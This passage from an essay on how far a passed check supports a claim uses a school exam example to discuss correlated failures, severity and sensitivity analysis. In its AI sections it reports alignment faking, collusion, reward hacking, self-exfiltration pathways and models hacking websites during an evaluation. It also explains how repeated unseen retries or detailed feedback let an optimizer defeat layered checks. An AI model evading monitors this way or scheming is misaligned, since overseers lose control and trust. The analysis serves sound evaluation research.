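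Shared faults also make up a larger proportion of the remaining faults as testers remove the others. In a German experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, 12 of the 104 faults found were in the specification given to all three teams. After acceptance testing, according to Bishop, specification faults made up 10 of the remaining 18. Like the three teams, the five checks on the teaching programme rely on a shared specification, in this case the state's definition of what pupils should learn. If that definition leaves out mathematical reasoning, the programme can pass all five checks even if teachers neglect mathematical reasoning.

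Keeping teams apart can make some errors more likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, but that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. People who design checks face the same choice. Working separately makes them less likely to copy one another's mistakes, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake in the brief they all received.

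### Causal methods that agree on a wrong answer

Researchers often treat agreement between two methods as evidence that both are right. One formal version of this reasoning is the *overidentification test*, which economists use when they have more than one instrument for the same cause. Each instrument gives its own estimate of the cause's effect, and the test passes if the estimates are about equal.

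Suppose the state wants to know how many exam points a pupil gains from one point of learning, and the true answer is 1. It has randomly assigned some pupils to the teaching programme and others to a tutoring scheme. Dividing each scheme's effect on scores by its effect on learning gives an estimate:

| Scheme | Effect on learning | Score gain from learning | Score gain from drilling | Estimate |
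|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching programme | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Tutoring | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

The estimates agree exactly, so the test passes, but both are 50 per cent too high. If *b* is the true effect of a point of learning, *a* is a scheme's effect on learning and *c* is its effect on scores by other routes, the estimate is *b* + *c*/*a*. The test checks whether *c*/*a* is the same for every instrument, not whether it is zero. Two schemes that use the same teaching materials could well have the same ratio of drilling to learning. If tutoring involved no drilling, its estimate would be 1 and the test would fail, but the state would still need other evidence to tell which estimate was wrong.

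Huber and colleagues prove a similar result for two quite different ways to estimate the effect of a treatment that researchers did not assign at random. The *back-door* method compares the outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same measured characteristics. The *front-door* method estimates the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome, then combines them.

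Suppose that keen head teachers adopt the programme and that their pupils would have learned 2 points more than others anyway. The programme adds 3 points of learning, each worth one exam point, and has no bypass. Pupils in the programme score 5 points higher, so the back-door estimate is 5. They have also learned 5 points more, so the front-door estimate is 5 × 1 = 5. The true effect is 3. Both estimates include the 2 points that these pupils would have gained without the programme.

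Theorem 3 in Huber and colleagues' paper shows that the two methods must give the same answer whenever the independence condition behind their mediation test holds. Keen head teachers do not break that condition, so they bias both methods by the same amount.

The two methods can also agree when there is a bypass. Suppose the programme is assigned at random and pupils reach one of three levels of learning. Without the programme, 40 per cent reach the low level, 40 per cent the middle and 20 per cent the high. With it, the shares are 20, 40 and 40 per cent. If the programme directly adds 2 points to scores at the low and high levels and subtracts 3 at the middle level, its direct effects average zero in both groups. The two estimates then agree, although the programme has changed every pupil's score by a route other than learning. Huber and colleagues think it more useful to test the independence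 condition itself, which would fail in this case.

### Agreement between methods with different biases

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that each of two methods has a 20 per cent chance of a serious bias and that sampling error is negligible. If the bias has the same source and size in both methods, they agree whether or not it is present, so agreement leaves the chance of bias at 20 per cent. If the sources are independent, the methods agree when neither is biased (64 per cent) or when both are biased by the same amount (at most 4 per cent). Agreement then reduces the chance that they are wrong to at most 4/68, or about 6 per cent.

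Researchers call this approach *triangulation*. It works best when they can say in advance which way each method is likely to err. A holdout exam in the usual format probably overstates what pupils have learned, because drilling raises its scores too. An exam in an unfamiliar format probably understates it, because the layout confuses some pupils who know the mathematics. If the first shows a gain of 8 points and the second a gain of 6, and the state is right about the direction of each error, the true gain lies between 6 and 8. Agreement between these two exams is much better evidence than agreement between two exams in the usual format.

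A third measure could use a different kind of evidence, such as how well pupils do in a later science course that requires the same mathematics. But a distortion that affects all three measures, such as keeping weak pupils out of the tested year, would still go undetected. Triangulating with more methods therefore helps only to the extent that we are right about what could affect each one. EvilGenie, for example, combines hidden tests, a file check and a judge, which work in different ways.

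### Shared failures among alignment techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to *alignment techniques*, methods of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. These are safeguards rather than checks, but their failures combine in the same way. Dung and Mai note that ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together in one in 10 billion cases if the failures were independent, but in 10 per cent of cases if the failures were perfectly correlated.

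Dung and Mai examine seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* uses another model's judgements, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- *Debate* trains models to argue opposite sides before a human judge.
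- *Representation engineering* finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai used arguments and published findings to judge whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. The table is based on their summary.

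| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
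| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The cheapest techniques share the most failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation might fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback under five of those six. If a developer used all three, they might all fail for the same reason. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one condition, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model.

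The analysis helps identify which combinations of techniques deserve testing, but it doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Each entry in the summary records only whether a technique might fail under a condition, not how often the condition occurs or how likely the technique is to fail under it. Two techniques that share one very common condition could fail together more often than two that share five rare ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say their list of conditions is not exhaustive. A condition missing from the list could affect all seven techniques. Testers have the same problem when they plant only bypasses they can imagine.

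Some entries are also debatable. The summary lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion that the models working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting those would raise its failure conditions from two to four and make it look more similar to the other techniques. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they differ so much from the training methods.

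### Unseen retries and detection that stops the search

How much several layers help also depends on what happens after a check detects a bypass. The optimizer may discard the action and try another, or the first detection may end the search, as when a school dismisses a teacher caught altering answer sheets.

Let *J* be the chance that a bypass gets past every check. If the first detection stops the optimizer, its first attempt either succeeds or ends the search, so its chance of ever succeeding is *J*. If it can make *N* attempts with different bypasses and nobody reacts to the failures, its chance of at least one success is

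1 − (1 − *J*)ᴺ

The table compares the two situations, using the checks from the start of the section.

| Checks | Stopped at first detection | 100 unseen attempts | 10,000 unseen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Five checks, independent misses | 0.032% | 3.1% | 96% |
| Five checks, 2% of bypasses invisible to all | 2.0% | 87% | over 99.9% |

If the first detection stops the optimizer, going from one check to five independent ones reduces its chance of success by a factor of 625. If it can make 10,000 unseen attempts, the four extra checks reduce its chance only from almost 100 per cent to 96 per cent. Even when the checks miss some of the same cases, the extra checks reduce the risk tenfold if detection stops the search, but they make almost no difference if the optimizer can retry thousands of times.

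Retries become still more effective if the optimizer learns which check it failed. Without this information, it needs about 3,100 attempts on average to get past five independent checks. If it can find out which check caught it and change only the part of the action that the check detected, it needs about 5 attempts per check, or about 25 in total. Detailed feedback helps honest people correct mistakes, but it also lets an optimizer defeat the checks one at a time.

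Stopping at the first detection helps only if the optimizer doesn't know beforehand which bypasses will pass. Volkswagen's engineers knew the test schedule, so they could design a bypass that would pass without being caught first. An optimizer that can practise on a copy of the checks can make its failed attempts there and use only a successful bypass in the real system.

Stopping one person also does not stop a search that many people carry out. Suppose 1,000 teachers each try one bypass and the state dismisses everyone it catches. If 2 per cent of bypasses are invisible to all five checks, about 20 teachers will still succeed.

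A strict rule also works only if false alarms are very rare. If each of the five checks wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest actions and these errors are independent, about 10 per cent of honest actions will trigger at least one check. A school that took 100 honest actions would almost certainly be stopped. The state could investigate each alarm before acting, but then a teacher who explains away a genuine detection gets another attempt.

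## What would justify a stronger claim than a passed check?

Every useful empirical claim covers cases nobody has examined. Doctors rely on a trial of a few thousand patients when they treat millions of others, and engineers open a bridge to traffic without trying every possible load. So the fact that an action is untried can't be the only reason a passed check fails to support a claim about it. That argument would also rule out the doctors' and engineers' inferences, and it would give no particular reason to distrust mediation or holdout tests.

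### Severe testing

In *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, the philosopher Mayo (2021) answers a version of this objection from Alan Chalmers. Chalmers said that a theory that passes a test might be right about that experiment and wrong everywhere else. He concluded that if only severe tests can support a claim, such tests cannot support theories or even simple experimental laws.

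Mayo replies that severity never required infallibility. She calls a rival hypothesis "rigged" if, by definition, it agrees with whatever evidence supports the original claim. Anyone can invent such a rival to any claim, so a method that accepted rigged rivals would reject every true hypothesis. Her example is research on how heavy exposure to radioactive material affects blood vessels. Researchers can infer the same effects in anyone similarly exposed, because they can check whether the exposure is similar.

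*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2026) sets two conditions for evidence. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A check with a high miss probability is not severe, because a false claim would usually pass it.

For the mediation test that estimated a bypass of 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.5 to 3.5, the severity of the claim "the bypass is below 1 point" is the chance that a bypass of exactly 1 point would have produced an estimate above 0.5. The table gives the severity of several such claims for that study and for one with the same estimate and 36 times as many pupils.

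| Claim about the bypass | Original study | 36 times as many pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 points | 50% | 50% |
| Below 1 point | 63% | 97.5% |
| Below 2 points | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Below 3 points | 95% | over 99.9% |

The original study gives good support to "below 3 points" but very little to "below 1 point". Mayo recommends always reporting at least one claim that the data do not support, which here could be "below 0.5 points".

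Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers reject this approach. They hold that evidence depends only on how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses. Mayo objects that the data can strongly favour a claim just because its rival is weak. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" by an infinite factor, although the true share could be 30 per cent. Similarly, 1,000 clean trials strongly favour "no bypass" over a bypass rate of 1 in 100 but barely favour it over 1 in 10,000. Mayo accepts that this problem affects comparisons between two hypotheses, not Bayesian reasoning in general. A tester can avoid it by considering every bypass rate that matters.

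### Does selection by an optimizer change the argument?

On one view, an optimizer is only another change of conditions. Patients outside a trial differ from those in it, and nobody concludes that the trial was worthless. People also select strongly in ordinary life, for example when companies keep the products that sell best, and experience still helps them predict what will work. A critic who answers every clean result by suggesting an unknown bypass is relying on an explanation that no clean result could rule out, and would reject an honest teaching programme as readily as a corrupt one.

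The opposing view is that ordinary new cases arise regardless of what the test missed. For example, nobody is exposed to radiation because earlier studies overlooked something about them. But an optimizer favours the cases that the test missed.

Severity helps to settle part of this disagreement. Suppose that testers examine 1,000 random actions and find no bypass. The claim that fewer than 1 in 100 actions use one has then passed a very severe test, because 1,000 clean results would be almost impossible at that rate. But the same result does not severely test the claim that the best of 100,000 actions does not use a bypass. If 1 action in 10,000 uses one, that claim is probably false, yet the testers would still have found no bypass 90 per cent of the time. The rival hypothesis isn't rigged either, because it predicts that the goal will improve much less than the proxy among the highest-scoring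 actions, and the state can measure whether this happens.

The second view therefore seems right about what the original check supports. The first is right that this is an ordinary lack of evidence, which a better test can reduce. One such test is to run the optimizer during the trial and measure the goal for the actions it selects. Later cases will then resemble the tested ones, unless the optimizer becomes stronger after the trial or, like Volkswagen's software, behaves differently when it detects a test.

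### Restricting the permitted actions

The state can forbid untested actions instead of extending the claim to them. Suppose again that a bypass adds 6 standard deviations to the proxy and nothing to the goal. If testers examine 1,000 actions, discard any that use the bypass and let the optimizer choose only from the rest, its choice improves the goal by about 3.2 standard deviations. An unrestricted search of 100,000 actions improves it by only 1.5. Without the bypass, the unrestricted search would improve the goal by 4.4, so the restriction would reduce the improvement by 1.2.

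A looser rule limits the strength of selection. The optimizer ranks all the actions, and the state picks one at random from the top 1 per cent instead of taking the best. If a share *p* of all actions use a bypass and the state picks from the top share *q*, then

P(the chosen action uses a bypass) ≤ *p*/*q*

The chance reaches this limit when every bypass action is in the top group. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 100, the limit is 1 per cent and the average gain in the goal is about 2.6. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can say only that *p* is below about 0.3 per cent, so with the same *q* the limit is 30 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent requires about 30,000 clean trials.

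Both rules require a description of actions that captures everything that matters. A state might permit only "the published lessons, taught three hours a week", but a teacher can give exactly those lessons and also read out leaked answers. Combinations are also a problem, because testers can try each part of a programme with 20 optional parts separately, but there are more than a million ways to combine them. An action that was harmless in the trial can also become harmful when the stakes rise, as they did in Chicago in 1996.

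### Equivalence tests

An ordinary mediation test is easier to pass with a small study. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the bypass is at least as large as a margin stated in advance, and passes the programme only if the data contradict that assumption.

Suppose that the programme raises exam scores by 5 points and the state will tolerate a bypass of up to 1 point in either direction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against a bypass of 1 point or more and the other against −1 point or less. The programme passes both if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. The original study's estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.53, so its 90 per cent interval is

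0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.53, or about −2.0 to 3.0

The study passed the ordinary test but fails this one. No estimate from a study of that size could have passed, because a 5-point interval cannot fit inside the permitted 2-point range.

If the estimate stayed at 0.5, the programme would pass with about 25 times as many pupils in the study. (The earlier figure of 36 came from a 95 per cent interval, which is wider.) A state planning a new study also has to allow for the estimate to vary by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, it needs about 20 times as many pupils as the original study if the true bypass is zero, and about 58 times as many if the true bypass is 0.5 points. Reversing the burden of proof therefore means that a programme whose true bypass is acceptably small can fail simply because the state cannot afford a large enough study.

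The test also depends on the margin. If officials choose it after seeing the results, they can set it just above the upper end of the interval. Even a margin set beforehand applies only to the average, so a large bypass in a few classrooms could leave the average well within the margin until other schools copied those classrooms. An equivalence test also relies on all the causal assumptions of the mediation test that supplied the estimate.

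### Sensitivity analysis

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the tester relaxes one of those assumptions and calculates how wrong it must be to overturn the conclusion. For example, in *Heterogeneous interventional effects with multiple mediators*, Rubinstein, Branson and Kennedy (2023) derive bounds on the effect through a mediator when unmeasured causes affect both the mediator and the outcome. They apply the method to a survey from February 2021 to study how much COVID-19 vaccination reduced depression by changing people's social isolation or worries about health. Their method allows flexible statistical models, but the idea is easier to see in the straight-line model of the teaching programme.

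Suppose that the programme raises both learning and exam scores by 5 points. In the regression, each extra point of learning goes with 0.9 extra exam points, and the programme has a direct effect of 0.5. Together these account for the whole gain, since 5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 5. Now let *g* be the part of the 0.9 that really comes from home support and other unmeasured causes. A point of learning is then worth only 0.9 − *g*, and the bypass must account for the rest of the gain:

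*c* = 5 − 5 × (0.9 − *g*) = 0.5 + 5*g*

| Part of the 0.9 due to unmeasured causes (*g*) | True bypass | Share of the exam gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 20% |
| 0.3 | 2 points | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3 points | 60% |

The bypass reaches the 1-point margin when *g* is only 0.1. The state can judge whether that is likely by comparing it with a cause it has measured. Suppose that adding parents' education to the regression lowered the value of a point of learning from 0.95 to 0.9. The remaining unmeasured causes would need to matter about twice as much as parents' education for the bypass to reach the margin, and home support could well matter that much.

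A larger sample does not remove this problem. With 36 times as many pupils, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval would be about 0.92, so the programme would pass the equivalence test. But a *g* of 0.016 would raise that upper end to 1 point. The larger study's result would be very precise, but it would still depend on home support having almost no influence.

The state can do the same calculation for drilling that raises the learning test as well as the exam. If *k* of the 5 points on the learning test come from drilling, real learning has risen by only 5 − *k*, and

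*c* = 5 − 0.9 × (5 − *k*) = 0.5 + 0.9*k*

The bypass reaches 1 point when *k* is about 0.56 and accounts for half of the exam gain when *k* is about 2.2. Reporting these figures lets other people say exactly where they disagree. For example, a teacher who knows the learning test copies the exam's formats can say that *k* is probably above 0.56, and the state then has to defend its assumption or find a better test.

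These calculations show how large an unmeasured influence would have to be but don't measure its actual size. The comparison with parents' education is also less useful under strong selection. It may be a reasonable guide to *g*, because schools can't easily change what happens at home. But *k* depends on how teachers behave and will grow if the state rewards whatever raises both scores.

### Negative controls for named pathways

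The tester can also use a *negative control*, a case in which the lever should have no effect through the goal but would have one through a particular bypass. For instance, if the programme teaches only algebra, it should barely affect scores on the geometry questions in the same exam. Drilling pupils on question formats should raise their scores on both algebra and geometry.

Suppose geometry scores don't change, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The upper limit on the gain from drilling is then about 0.5 points at 95 per cent confidence. This limit holds for algebra only if drilling helps equally with both subjects. If it helps half as much with geometry, the limit for algebra is 1 point. Learning algebra may also improve pupils' geometry a little, and that improvement could be mistaken for an effect of drilling.

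A negative control is more convincing if testers have shown that it can fail. The state could deliberately drill some classes, without teaching them any new mathematics, and see whether their geometry scores rise. If the scores don't rise, the clean result was worthless. Any rise can be used to estimate how often the control would miss drilling of that strength.

Testers of AI systems can use a task that no honest attempt can pass. If the tests for a programming problem contradict its instructions, an agent that follows the instructions must fail, so a pass suggests that the agent wrote its code to fit the tests. Some of the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie were accidentally like this. But an agent that doesn't cheat on such problems might still cheat on solvable ones to save effort.

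Each control checks only the pathway the tester had in mind. Leaked algebra questions would not raise geometry scores, so the control in the example would pass however widely the questions had leaked. To test for a leak, the state would need another control, such as a set of algebra questions written on the morning of the exam.

### Proofs and lists of pathways

Engineers can sometimes prove that a pathway does not exist. Suppose pupils take the exam on computers, and engineers prove from the system's design that only a pupil's own account can change that pupil's answers. The proof covers every sequence of commands the design allows, including those nobody has tried, so an optimizer cannot find an exception however long it searches. This is the only one of the remedies that gives certification in the full sense, though only for the system the engineers specified.

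The real exam includes more than that system. A teacher can read out the answers, log in with a pupil's password, or tell weak pupils to stay at home. The computers may also have a hardware fault that the design leaves out. No theorem about accounts shows that the exam measures mathematical knowledge. The proof removes some arrows from the causal graph, but only observation can show that the graph describes the school.

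When a system is too complicated for proofs, developers may list the pathways and argue that each one is unlikely. The AI company Anthropic does this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Part of the report assesses the risk from *misalignment*, roughly the tendency of an AI model to act against what its developers and users intend. It covers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic also defends a separate claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", which it needs to draw a conclusion about the overall risk from those eight pathways.

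In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls the list of eight threats useful and necessary but not sufficient. Once developers have prepared for those particular threats, they no longer represent unexpected ones. The blogger argues that the threats would be better evidence if they worked like a holdout set, with nobody planning specifically for them. The post also points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

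Developers can roughly estimate how many pathways a list omits by asking a second team to write its own list independently. Suppose the first team names 8 pathways and the second names 10, with 5 appearing on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 8, so its 10 pathways are probably about five eighths of the total, which would be 16. The two lists contain 13 different pathways, so about 3 are missing from both. This estimate is probably too low, because pathways that one team finds hard to imagine are usually hard for the other team too.

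### Measuring the goal after approval

None of these methods anticipates everything people will do once a lever is approved and the proxy is rewarded. The state can keep measuring the goal and withdraw its approval if the proxy and the goal diverge. This lets it observe the effects of what people actually do to optimize the proxy, so it doesn't need to imagine a bypass beforehand.

How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the state notices the bypass. Suppose a bypass adds 5 points in 1 per cent of classrooms in the first year, and that share doubles every year as schools copy one another. A yearly secret exam can detect an average distortion of at least 0.5 points. The average distortion is 0.05 points in the first year and 0.4 in the fourth, so the exam does not detect it until the fifth year, when it is 0.8 points and 16 per cent of classrooms are affected. Checking the highest-scoring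 classrooms separately would probably expose the bypass earlier.

Anthropic corrected a published risk rating after finding a pathway it had missed. In February 2026, it rated the risk from its models as very low. It later found that it had run conversations with contractors without its usual biological-weapons filters, on platforms that its February report had not considered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It still raised the February rating to low, and said that other unknown problems of the same kind now seemed more likely. The correction was sensible, but the gap had already existed for months.

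Revocable approval works badly when the harm is permanent. Stopping prescriptions of encainide and flecainide after CAST could not help the patients who had already died. Revocable approval also requires someone willing to withdraw it. thezvi expects AI companies to change their own thresholds if a model crosses one in a way that looks harmless, and argues that rules should be much harder to relax when a release is pending. A state that has promised voters a successful programme has a similar incentive to explain away a bad result. The state can make a bad result harder to explain away by publishing the conditions for withdrawal before it sees any results, and by having someone outside the education department run the secret exam.

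### A model statement for a passed check

A state that used several of these methods could report the result of its trial like this. The numbers come from the larger study, whose upper limit of 0.92 rises to 1.42 if *g* is 0.1:

> We tested the published lessons in 400 schools, taught for three hours a week over one year. The programme raised exam scores by 5 points. On average, routes that avoid learning added less than 1.5 of those points, at 95 per cent confidence, but the data do not show that they added less than 0.5. The 1.5-point limit allows for unmeasured causes such as home support, provided that they account for no more than 0.1 of the 0.9 exam points that go with each point of learning. It may not hold in any one classroom. We looked separately for drilling and leaked questions and found neither. We could not detect routes that also raise our learning test, such as keeping weak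 pupils out of the tested year. Schools earned no rewards for exam scores during the trial, and nobody selected lessons because they raised scores. We make no claim about other lessons, longer hours or schools that compete on their results. We will withdraw this statement if exam gains exceed gains on the yearly secret exam by more than 1.5 points, if the state attaches rewards to the exam, or if more than 5 per cent of schools change the lessons.

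This claim is much weaker than certification, but a school can use it to decide whether to adopt the programme, and a critic can see which assumption to challenge. The claim would stop applying once the state began to reward exam scores. Officials, who probably wanted the programme for that purpose, would then need a new trial with the rewards in place.

AI developers already use graded language instead of certification. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, attributing the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)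 for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating, stating that this risk "is low, as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report".

The wording does not claim that there is no risk, and the change of rating shows that new evidence can alter the rating. The Risk Report also names the pathways and acknowledges several ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Unlike the model statement, the sentence in the system card has no numerical bound, level of confidence or condition for withdrawal. A bound would be hard to justify because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and an invented number could mislead people more than the word "low" does. A condition for withdrawal would be easier to supply, because Anthropic could say in advance what kind of incident would raise the rating above low.

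Some statements about these systems come closer to the model in their scope. In the same system card, Anthropic says that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a serious way around the AI model's safeguards. That describes the result of a search and doesn't rule out that other people will find one. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected another risk assessment to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not all of it.

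METR (2026) is more explicit still in its summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR says it did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The summary will not satisfy readers who want to know whether the model is safe, but they will not mistake a test of research ability for evidence about misalignment.
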